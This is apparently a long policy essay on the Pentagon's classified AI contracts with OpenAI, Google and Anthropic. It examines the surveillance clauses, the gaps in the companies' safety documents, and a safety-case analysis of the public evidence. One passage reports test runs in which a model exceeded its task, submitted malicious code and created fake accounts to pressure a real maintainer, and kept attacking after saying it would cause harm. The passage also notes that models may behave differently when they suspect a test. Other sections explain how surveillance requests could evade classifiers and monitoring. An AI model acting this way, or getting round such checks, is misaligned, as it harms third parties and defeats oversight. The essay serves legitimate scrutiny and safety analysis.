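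Carson's argument about "surveillance" has weaknesses. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", but the contract refers to "domestic surveillance", so the definition may not carry over. The amendment also expressly covers the "use" of purchased information. A court would hesitate to adopt a reading that gave those words no effect, though Carson could reply that they still apply to tracking. He also thinks "the Department understands" is weaker than a plain prohibition. A law firm's chief executive, whose informal view Mowshowitz also reprints, thought the phrase might help a court determine what both sides meant.

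Carson's reading probably fails when the Pentagon follows identified Americans over time, but it has a fair chance of holding up when the Pentagon runs one-off searches of a crowd. Carson called the amendment an improvement if officials apply it in good faith. He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds (The Intercept, 2026), so he isn't a neutral critic, but anyone can check his argument against the text.

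The negotiations with Anthropic give his reading some indirect support. According to Mowshowitz, who relied partly on private sources, the Pentagon insisted to the end on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. Days later, it accepted OpenAI's clause on much the same practice. It may have believed it was giving up little by accepting the clause, or it may have been willing to concede to OpenAI what it would not concede to Anthropic.

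Carson doubted that the contract excludes the intelligence agencies, telling The Intercept, "I don't believe that provision is in the contract." He reasoned that barring the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite imagery would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent work such as the war with Iran. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan, those agencies and the Defense Intelligence Agency could not use the models without a separate contract modification. OpenAI has published no such clause, only a statement that the department "affirmed" the restriction. Even a firm exclusion would leave open whether an NSA analyst on a joint task force could ask a colleague from another unit to run a search with the models.

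### Does the contract freeze today's law?

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that a later, more permissive law would not loosen the limits on its models. This would be a valuable protection because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives.

The best evidence for OpenAI's claim is that the testing clause cites Directive 3000.09 as "dtd 25 January 2023", because a dated citation in a contract normally refers to that version. The rest of the text supports the claim less. The weapons prohibition refers to whatever law or department policy "requires", with no date. The surveillance clauses cite the National Security Act of 1947 and the FISA Act of 1978, but those years are part of the statutes' names. Congress has amended both many times, and the contract surely doesn't refer to their original wording.

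Several critics reached a similar conclusion. The law firm's chief executive called "applicable laws" a "moving target". Mowshowitz could see a case for freezing the directive but not the surveillance laws. An OpenAI executive said the company had intended "all lawful use" to mean uses that were lawful when the parties signed. *All Lawful Use*, an analysis on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that this "is not how contract law usually works". One party's private intention generally doesn't bind the other. Tillipman was more cautious, because a clause elsewhere could set the date that determines which laws apply. If such a clause exists, OpenAI could answer most of its critics by publishing it.

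An update to Pentagon policy may test how OpenAI's contract is read. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June giving the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. If the new version drops the senior review, OpenAI would presumably say that the old testing standards still bind any use of its models, and the Pentagon might say that only current policy counts. The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days, but not to tell them how it reads OpenAI's contract.

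Freezing the directive would also protect less than it seems to, because the 2023 version already permits autonomous weapons.

### Google, Anthropic and xAI

The reported wording of Google's contract is weaker than OpenAI's. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*, the contract describes the system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and says it "should not be used" for them "without appropriate human oversight and control". In contracts, "should not" usually expresses an expectation, while "shall not" creates a duty. The oversight condition may also apply to both uses, which would allow mass surveillance with appropriate human supervision. Google's wording is broader in one respect, because it names target selection, which OpenAI's printed clauses don't mention.

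Google also has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported. The clause covers only lawful decisions, so on paper Google could object to an unlawful one, but the Pentagon would be the first to decide whether a decision was lawful. OpenAI's excerpts contain neither this clause nor a veto. The evidence for Google's terms is thin, since they come from a report by The Information that cited one person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with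 the Pentagon*.

Anthropic wanted its two limits to hold regardless of what the law allowed. The text of its 2025 contract isn't public, but Michael disclosed that during the failed negotiations the Pentagon had offered to ensure human oversight and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's lawyers saw that phrase as a loophole because the Pentagon could decide that an override was not appropriate. The word "appropriate" also appears in Directive 3000.09 and in Google's reported clause.

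The public has some of xAI's contract documents but not its classified terms. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They cover the prototype agreements that all four companies signed in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each, and some later amendments. Only OpenAI's papers include the expansion to classified networks. The Intercept found a section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's papers but not in Google's or xAI's. This comparison proves little, because the outlet was still waiting for Google's and xAI's classified agreements.

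### Ending the contract as a remedy

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement over a breach, "as with any contract". But Tillipman explains that under the standard federal rules, a supplier in a dispute normally has to keep working and seek compensation later. Those rules don't automatically apply to "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of deal that the Pentagon uses for prototypes. Under those agreements, a supplier has whatever termination rights it negotiated.

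In March, Tillipman could not tell which type of agreement OpenAI had signed. The papers that The Intercept obtained make the more flexible type, an "other transaction", more likely, because OpenAI's classified terms appear as an amendment to its prototype deal, and Anthropic's equivalent deal from July 2025 was an "other transaction". If so, everything depends on a termination clause that OpenAI has not published.

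Even a strong right to terminate is a limited safeguard. OpenAI could use it only after misuse had happened and the company had learned of it. It would have to withdraw its models from every user, including those who had followed the rules, and risk a lawsuit over disputed words such as "deliberate". The Pentagon might also refuse to stop using the models. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the government was prepared to use its powers to keep Claude if Anthropic ordered the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

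### Execution, and the clauses nobody has seen

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI giving his own opinion, argued in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that people were spending too much effort on the "legalese". He thought the real test of the deal would be the safeguards OpenAI builds and its ability to monitor use. In his view, the contract matters because it sets out a shared understanding of what the models are for and lets OpenAI run its filters and place its engineers with the customer. He added that it was too soon to "declare victory".

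Barak is right that a perfect clause would achieve nothing if nobody could detect a breach. But his argument also depends on the contract terms that let OpenAI run its filters, which OpenAI has not published. A LessWrong commenter on Barak's essay warned that technical safeguards without legal backing would invite the Pentagon to look for ways around them. The commenter thought that having an outside party or a large number of employees see the contract was more important than arguing over the excerpts.

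That objection is strong because the unpublished clauses could include a definition of "surveillance" that confirms Carson's reading or refutes it. Another clause could give the permission for all lawful purposes priority over the prohibitions, or let the Pentagon override a filter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considered the March wording a significant improvement, told The Atlantic that the public could only choose whether to trust OpenAI.

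The freedom-of-information release has so far made this problem more visible but has not solved it, because the Pentagon blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. That section may contain the terms on filters and monitoring, or something much more routine.

Another document in the release described "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that the document was not the final version. OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase and that OpenAI had rejected it. The Pentagon said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Neither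 had produced the final text when The Intercept published the article in September. The 27 February amendment has a section under the same heading, but the Pentagon redacted its contents.

The denials may well be true, since drafts sometimes end up in the wrong file. OpenAI attributes the phrase to the Pentagon, so it is still decent evidence of what the Pentagon wanted in early 2026, but it is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the lawyer's reversal doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the company.

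The complete, signed contract would show whether it defines "surveillance", whether it cites laws as they stood on a particular date, and which provision prevails when a filter blocks a lawful request. Readers still would not know how the Pentagon's lawyers interpret "deliberate" in a classified memo or what analysts type into the system.

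## How much do tests of the public model say about the classified one?

Anyone with an account can test the public versions of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. The results are a reasonable guide to what the same company's classified model can do and to the refusals it has learned most firmly, but a poor guide to classifiers and monitoring, which depend on settings, logs and staff that outsiders can't see. The companies' safety documents don't supply the missing information, because most describe the public products.

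### What the companies' documents cover

Anthropic wrote its constitution, a document on how Claude should think and behave, for "mainline, general-access Claude models". It says some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit the document. Claude Gov is probably one of them, since only people who work in classified environments can use it. According to one source in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), the models can run on top secret systems.

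Anthropic said in its Claude Gov announcement that the variant had gone through the same safety testing as every other Claude model, but it gave no results. The same tests can produce different scores, and some presumably did, because Anthropic advertised that Claude Gov refuses less when it handles classified information. For its public models, the company publishes system cards, which report its tests and their results. It does not appear to have published one for Claude Gov.

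*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that if a developer can't show its evidence even to confidential reviewers, its claim may serve as context but not as grounds for concluding that a model is safe enough. The rule was written for papers at a machine-learning conference, but it makes sense for company announcements too. Anthropic may well have shown its Claude Gov results to the Pentagon, but the public has only the company's word that the testing happened.

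OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), describes how its models should behave, and it went further on paper. The October 2025 version committed that nobody should use the models to facilitate mass surveillance. OpenAI applied this "across all deployments of our models", which should include classified ones. But it limited several other commitments to consumer products such as ChatGPT, including a promise to be open about significant changes to a model's behaviour. OpenAI could therefore tune a government model differently without breaking any promise to tell the public.

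OpenAI has since revised the Spec, reorganising its guidance around five values in an update on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He judged the document as a whole, so his verdict is weak evidence about any single commitment.

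Even a document that covered every deployment would leave out most of the safety stack. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. The Spec is also partly a target, because OpenAI usually aims to keep it up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. OpenAI admits that training sometimes produces behaviour that contradicts the Spec.

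Companies also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections they add as those capabilities grow. These frameworks focus on catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, OpenAI's Boaz Barak urged the industry to track surveillance the same way, which suggests that it wasn't doing so in March 2026. A company could therefore follow its framework without testing whether its model helps an agency monitor protesters.

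### Exemptions in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The law does not require companies to publish much more. The EU AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a general model that a company also sells to European businesses is still covered. A variant built only for American security agencies is exempt, and it would probably fall outside the act anyway because it isn't offered on the European market. European filings may therefore contain useful evidence about the model a government variant was built from, but not about the variant itself.

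California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the largest models, comes closer to covering the variants. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, and Claude Gov could arguably count as a modified version. But developers may redact these reports to protect national security, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The law is also about catastrophic risk, defined by mass casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage, so even an unredacted report could satisfy it without mentioning surveillance.

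### Refusals

Suppose a researcher sends public Claude 200 requests to build profiles of named protesters, and it declines 190. The researcher has learned how one version of the public product responded to those wordings, but may not know whether the refusals came from the model's training or from a filter around it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out two further limits for testers who have only the commercial product. Its guardrails can hide what the model would otherwise do, and caps on requests can keep samples too small for reliable statistics.

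Several things could change the result on a classified network. The most direct is training, because Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less. Standing instructions also matter. If they identify the users as authorised intelligence analysts, the model may be more likely to comply with requests that would look sinister from an anonymous member of the public. Researchers can write similar instructions for the public model, but they have to guess the wording and invent the intelligence reports and databases that the classified model can search.

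The refusals that should carry over best are those the government does not want to remove, such as the undisputed limit on helping to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Even here, some government users have legitimate reasons to want exceptions. In 2025 Anthropic said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would give Claude to more than 10,000 staff, for work that included nuclear deterrence. A filter that blocks questions about warheads, though helpful on a public website, would get in the way of work at a weapons laboratory.

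Refusals about surveillance are less likely to transfer to the classified model. Surveillance is suspicious when a stranger proposes it, as public testers do, but collecting information about people is an intelligence analyst's job. Training that makes the model more useful for lawful collection could easily make it less likely to refuse unlawful collection.

### What the UK replay study found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has produced some of the best recent evidence that a model's behaviour depends on the setting. In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It left the models connected to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 model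 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI said no real-world harm resulted.

In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the worst run in a simulation without internet access. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it directly whether an attack would do harm.

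After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt someone. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

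In most outside tests of refusals, a tester describes something objectionable and records whether the model objects. An analyst might instead spend a day having the model clean up records, match names and fill gaps, without ever asking whether the project is acceptable. A model that condemns mass surveillance when asked about it could still do all of this work for a mass surveillance project.

The study is only indirect evidence for this. In its cybersecurity exercises, the model exceeded its instructions, whereas a surveillance safeguard has to make a model refuse instructions. AISI also tested ordinary variants, not Claude Gov. Still, the gap between answers and actions appeared in models from two companies, so it would be risky to assume that government variants lack it.

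Another problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the models suspecting a test rather than from better behaviour.

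Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its results were fabricated. It might behave better when it believes the consequences are real. An outsider who tests a public model with invented intelligence reports has the same difficulty, because the model may notice that the reports are fake, while those on the classified network are real.

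### Classifiers

A tester can learn what a public classifier blocks by sending many versions of a request and noting which ones get through. The results apply to a classified deployment only if it uses the same classifier, with the same threshold and the same ability to block. Claude Gov doesn't meet the last condition because its monitor only records risk scores, so a test of Anthropic's full public product would overstate Claude Gov's protection.

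For Claude Gov, a test of the public model without its filters is a better comparison. UK AISI runs some tests this way, and its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that switching off the classifiers reveals what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. Ordinary customers can't switch them off. OpenAI says it runs its own filters on the Pentagon's networks, so tests of its full public product could be more informative if the filters on those networks can block requests and use settings similar to the public ones.

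Even an identical classifier would perform differently on classified work. Intelligence reports are full of references to weapons, attacks and named suspects, so a classifier tuned on public conversations would probably flag far too many of them. Somebody would have to raise its threshold or retrain it, and outsiders wouldn't see the change. For reasons like this, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators details of the deployment configuration and safeguards. They also acknowledge the security risk, since leaked details of a classifier would help people evade it.

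The public product may have no comparable surveillance safeguard to test. Companies have spent years on filters for biological weapons and hacking, but Barak described the Pentagon work as safety for applications that OpenAI knew less well. If OpenAI has built a surveillance classifier, it may exist only in the government deployment.

### Would monitoring catch mass surveillance?

Monitoring is the hardest layer to test from outside, even on a public product. A researcher can find out that a company closed an account, but not how many abusers it missed. On a classified network, how well monitoring works also depends on which logs are kept, whether they identify individual users, and who may read them.

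Barak nevertheless made a hopeful argument about monitoring in March. He wrote that no safety stack is perfect, but that an imperfect one could still prevent "mass" surveillance, because surveillance on that scale would require getting a great many requests past the safeguards unnoticed.

His claim can hold even if a classifier misses most requests. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 1% chance of flagging any one surveillance request and that a unit sends 500 of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 500 go unflagged is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the probability of at least one flag is about 99.3%.

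But a flag is useful only if someone recognises it as genuine. Suppose the same network also handles a million innocent requests a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000 a day. If the unit sends all its requests in one day, its five or so true flags are mixed with the 1,000 false ones, and a reviewer who opens a flag at random has about a 0.5% chance of finding a real case. If the unit spreads its requests over 100 days, a true flag appears only about once every 20 days.

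Reviewers could do much better by counting flags per user. Suppose 10,000 people send the million requests, 100 each, so that an innocent user gets one false flag every ten days on average. If a single account sends all 500 surveillance requests, and staff investigate every account that gets three or more flags in a day, they would catch that account about 88% of the time. They would mistakenly investigate only one or two accounts a day. On these assumptions Barak is right, and a weak classifier is enough.

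The assumptions are generous, though. If 50 analysts send ten requests each, each analyst averages 0.1 true flags a day, the same as an innocent colleague's rate of false flags. Analysts whose lawful work concerns people, such as counterintelligence staff, would collect many more false flags than average. And if the software between the analyst and the model sends every request under one shared account, reviewers can't count flags by user.

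The assumption that flags are independent is also doubtful. Large-scale surveillance is repetitive, and a classifier that misses one request will probably miss the same request with a different name. If the unit uses ten templates, 50 times each, and the classifier either catches or misses a whole template, the chance of at least one flag falls from 99.3% to about 9.6%. Large-scale surveillance may also take only one request, which at the illustrative rate has a 1% chance of being flagged. For example, an analyst could ask the model for a program that matches phone locations to home addresses, then run that program on records of ten million people.

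Readers who replied to Barak made a more basic objection. One argued that the main danger was that surveillance, seen without its context, would look like ordinary data analysis, rather than that the Pentagon would trick the model. The reader doubted that OpenAI had even a 50% chance of stopping the Pentagon if it acted in bad faith. Barak replied that the company faced similar problems with biological and cyber misuse and could use the same general process of measuring and reducing risks. He accepted that surveillance would need different detection methods, and was glad that OpenAI was not yet working with the intelligence agencies, where improper use might be harder to distinguish from normal work.

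Barak's own essay gives a good example of the difficulty, an imagined tax agency staffed by AI models, where the leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each model receives one taxpayer's case and one plausible instruction, and may have no information about why its superiors chose that person. OpenAI likewise says that its models rarely have full information about a user's situation or about what will happen to their answers. A monitor that reads the same text as the model lacks the same information, unless it can compare requests or identify who ordered the work.

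Anthropic has shown that monitoring can work at very large scale under better conditions. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where a model had broken into real systems during tests or training. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them, nearly 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. Barak's argument could still hold if monitoring included a second pass of this kind. If that pass discarded 99% of the 1,000 false flags in the earlier example and kept four of the five true ones, reviewers would have 14 cases to read.

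Anthropic held all the transcripts and was looking for concrete signs, such as public internet addresses. A classified deployment may offer neither advantage. Unlawful surveillance may leave no such signs in the text. Access to transcripts also matters, since an earlier, narrower search missed one of the four incidents because it left out some of the relevant ones. A supplier that retains no logs has nothing to search, and Barak acknowledged that such arrangements are a real difficulty.

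His argument also covers only large-scale surveillance. OpenAI's March amendment would prohibit deliberately tracking even one American, which might take ten requests. If each request had a 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of any flag would be less than one in ten.

### Failures transfer better than successes

A public test is more informative when the model fails it. If public Claude agrees to profile protesters after a little persuasion, Claude Gov, which is trained to refuse less, will probably agree too. But Claude Gov might still comply with a request that public Claude refuses. Failure isn't conclusive either, because a supplier could add protections for government users that the public never sees, but the known changes to Claude Gov reduce refusals.

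Trained refusals are the safeguard most likely to carry over to a classified network, because the supplier builds them into the model before delivery and they work even if nobody reads the logs. They are most dependable where the customer doesn't want to loosen them, so a public test is better evidence of how the classified model handles requests about nerve agents than of how it handles requests about location data. Classifiers come next, because the supplier can run the same software in both places but the government may want different settings. Monitoring is the least likely to carry over, because it depends on who reads the alerts and what else they know about the user's work, and no test of the public product can measure either.

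## Which assumptions does a judgement from public documents need?

In February, OpenAI asked itself in a public FAQ whether the Pentagon could use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI answered, "we are confident that this cannot happen", and cited its safety stack, its contract and existing law. An outsider who wants to conclude that OpenAI's safeguards prevent mass domestic surveillance in the classified deployment has to make seven assumptions:

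- The published documents are accurate.
- They are complete, at least in the sense that nothing left out changes their meaning.
- They describe the variant of the model that the Pentagon uses.
- The safeguards are switched on.
- Someone sees the alerts.
- Nothing important has changed since publication.
- A breach has consequences.

The same list works for any supplier. OpenAI is the best test case because it has published the most about its classified contract.

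### The evidence for each assumption

A judgement from public documents assumes that the documents are accurate. OpenAI quoted its contract clauses word for word, and a misquotation would be embarrassing if the contract came out. It described the filters and staff in its own words, which are harder to prove wrong. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". The accusation is weak evidence because it comes from a rival.

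Official papers can be unreliable too. The Intercept asked the Pentagon only for final, signed contract documents, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. But OpenAI and the Pentagon say the page promising "minimal refusal rates" came from a draft. A separate paper that both parties signed on 6 February shows that OpenAI accepted some version of that amendment, but not which one. The assumption that public documents are accurate would fail if the signed contract differed from the clauses OpenAI printed, or if an OpenAI engineer testified that the filters work differently than described.

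**Completeness.** OpenAI published only excerpts of its Pentagon contract, so an outsider has to assume that the unpublished parts don't weaken the published ones. Almost no public evidence supports this assumption. In a July letter to the Pentagon, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Warren is a critic of the administration, but her office's complaint is consistent with the blacked-out oversight section in OpenAI's contract papers. The assumption would be false if even one unpublished clause let the Pentagon override a filter.

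A judgement from public documents assumes that the documents describe the deployed model. OpenAI says its Pentagon models are safety-trained, but the blacked-out section on "OpenAI Mission Models" suggests that they may be a separate line. If they are, the documents about ChatGPT describe a related model, and ChatGPT's refusals about surveillance may not carry over to the deployed one. Internal tests in which the mission models accepted surveillance requests that ChatGPT declines would settle the question against OpenAI.

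A judgement from public documents assumes that the safeguards are **switched on**. The evidence for this is OpenAI's statement that it runs the safety stack itself. Even if that is true, a safeguard can be on and do very little, as with Claude Gov's monitor, which was running but could not block anything. A configuration record showing that the filters only log requests would refute the assumption, as would a duty to loosen filters on request, like the one in Google's reported contract.

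**Alerts.** OpenAI says that cleared researchers are "in the loop". The contract papers suggest that suppliers' engineers work closely with the military. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. This makes it more likely that company staff are present, but these engineers build the customer's tools and may have little time or reason to look for misuse. A backlog of unread alerts would refute the assumption that staff read them, as would a finding like the one that Anthropic could not read Claude Gov's risk scores.

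A judgement from public documents assumes that the contract terms and safeguards have not changed since OpenAI described them. This is already doubtful. OpenAI announced new contract language two days after its first post. Warren's letter notes that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's agreement replaced the February terms. On 8 July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced new principles, which OpenAI called "an evolution in our approach", driven partly by changes in safeguards. The red line on mass domestic surveillance remained, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still quoted it in late November. So the promise looks stable, but the safeguards behind it may not be the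 ones OpenAI described in February. A later amendment that weakened the surveillance wording would refute the assumption.

One assumption is that a breach would have consequences. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract after a breach, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to doubt that a supplier would dare. According to the California court, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline in February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might force it to supply Claude without its restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. While the appeals ruling stands, a supplier that enforces a red line takes a serious risk. If a breach were confirmed and OpenAI carried on as before, that would refute the assumption.

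### How the doubts add up

Suppose, generously, that each of the seven assumptions is 90% likely to be true. If they are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that all seven are true is 0.9^7, or about 48%.

They probably aren't independent, and without knowing how they are related, an outsider can only put limits on the answer. Each assumption carries a 10% doubt. In the worst case the doubts never overlap, so they add up to 70% and leave a 30% chance that everything holds. In the best case the assumptions all fail together or not at all, and the chance is 90%. For n assumptions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is:

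max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest p

The true figure is probably above 48%, because some of the assumptions could fail for the same reason. If the Pentagon had pressed OpenAI into giving up control of the filters, it would probably also have restricted who reads the alerts and made the contract harder to enforce. If those three assumptions are either all true or all false, they count as one, which leaves five instead of seven and raises the chance that all of them hold to 0.9^5, or 59%.

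But 90% is too high for some of the seven assumptions. If the chance that someone sees the alerts is only 50%, the chance that all seven hold can't exceed 50%, however likely the other six are. If the assumptions are independent and the other six stay at 90%, it falls to 27%. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out Bloomfield and Rushby's method for arguing that a system is safe, calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon.

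Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied that method to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part also had seven components, so they needed about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. They thought this would be extremely difficult to reach. The public evidence about OpenAI's deployment doesn't come close to supporting that much confidence in any of the seven assumptions here.

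Barrett and colleagues point out that adding any uncertain step lowers the overall probability, so a thorough argument can score worse than a careless one that leaves steps out. A 48% chance that the argument holds also doesn't imply a 52% chance of mass surveillance. The Pentagon may never attempt it, and OpenAI says the department considers it illegal and had no plans for it. The safeguards may also overlap, since a filter that blocks a request works even if nobody reads the alert. But the list assumes that a working filter would recognise surveillance, which is doubtful.

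### What a reassuring statement is worth

Companies often ask the public to accept several of these assumptions based on a post. How much should such a post change an outsider's mind?

Imagine 200 suppliers, 100 with strong safeguards and 100 with weak ones. Say 95 of the strong ones would publish a statement that their red lines are secure. Suppliers with weak safeguards also want to reassure their staff and customers, so perhaps 70 of them would publish the same statement. Of the 165 suppliers that publish it, 95 have strong safeguards, so for an outsider who reads the statement, the chance that the supplier's safeguards are strong rises from 50% to 58%.

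Silence would be more informative with these numbers. Only five strong suppliers and 30 weak ones say nothing, so a silent supplier has a 14% chance of being strong. This figure assumes that suppliers are free to speak, but a classified contract may forbid it, so it would be harsh to apply the figure to xAI.

OpenAI's newer principles barely change the 58% figure, because they repeat an earlier statement. A weak supplier that announced its red lines in February would almost certainly restate them in July.

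Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises Crawford and Sobel's 1982 result that as the interests of speaker and listener diverge, the listener learns less from the speaker's statements, and eventually nothing. OpenAI's interests are not that far from the public's, because a surveillance scandal would hurt the company too. But OpenAI also gains from being believed whether or not its safeguards work.

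*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) analyses a similar problem among AI agents that advertise their abilities to one another. Exaggeration becomes unprofitable when keeping it up costs more than it gains. Secrecy lowers that cost for suppliers of classified systems by making exposure less likely. If exposure would cost a company $1 billion but had only a 5% chance of happening, the expected cost would be $50 million, a quarter of the $200 million maximum value of OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal.

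### Sworn, costly and self-damaging statements

A statement is strong evidence when a supplier with weak safeguards would be unlikely to make it. Sworn testimony often meets that test, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side can produce contrary evidence. Suppose 60 of the 100 strong suppliers would swear to a detailed account of their filters, but only ten of the weak ones. A supplier that swears to such an account then has a 60 in 70 chance, or 86%, of being strong. Fewer strong suppliers make the statement than in the earlier example, but it is much better evidence because so few weak ones make it.

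Statements that make a company look bad are similarly credible, because a company is unlikely to invent a weakness to impress the public. Anthropic's admission that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts is only a partial example, because it also helped the company in court.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four ways in which a signal can be costly. A company can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, spend money up front that it can't recover, take on costs that it must keep paying later, or make an investment that it can recover over time if it behaves well. OpenAI's published clauses are a weak commitment of the first kind, since anyone can compare them with a later contract. Its cleared staff are expensive, but they also help the customer use the product, so a supplier with weak safeguards would want them too. Paying an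 outside auditor every year, and leaving the auditor free to publish bad results, would be more convincing because a supplier with weak safeguards would find it hard to keep doing so.

### Safety cases

Engineers set out arguments like this one in a format called a safety case. It consists of a claim about a system, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller steps, and evidence for each step. A safety case applies to a particular use in a particular setting, so one for ChatGPT would not cover a classified network. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the format to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and lists later uses in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

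The safety case format is useful here because it makes gaps visible. A company post can skip the steps between "we run the filters" and "this cannot happen", but a safety case lists each one, with its evidence or a blank where there is none. The writer also records "defeaters", which are reasons that would invalidate a step if true.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents an example case whose top claim is that a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The paper states that the case does not yet show the agent is safe to deploy, only that someone could make such a case after adding the specified controls and gathering the evidence.

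A safety case for OpenAI's claim about mass surveillance would look roughly like this:

| Step | Public support | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The documents are accurate | Partial: OpenAI quotes some clauses but only describes the filters | The signed contract, without its operational annexes |
| Nothing omitted changes their meaning | None | Definitions, override terms and the order in which clauses prevail |
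| They describe the deployed variant | OpenAI's assertion | Test results for the "Mission Models" |
| The safeguards are switched on | OpenAI's assertion | Sworn testimony on which filters can block requests and who can overrule them |
| Someone sees the alerts | OpenAI's assertion, in vague terms | The number of cleared reviewers and their usual response time |
| Nothing important has changed | Evidence against | A dated notice of each change to the contract or filters |
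| A breach has consequences | Weak: a general right to terminate | The termination clause and a count of breaches acted on |

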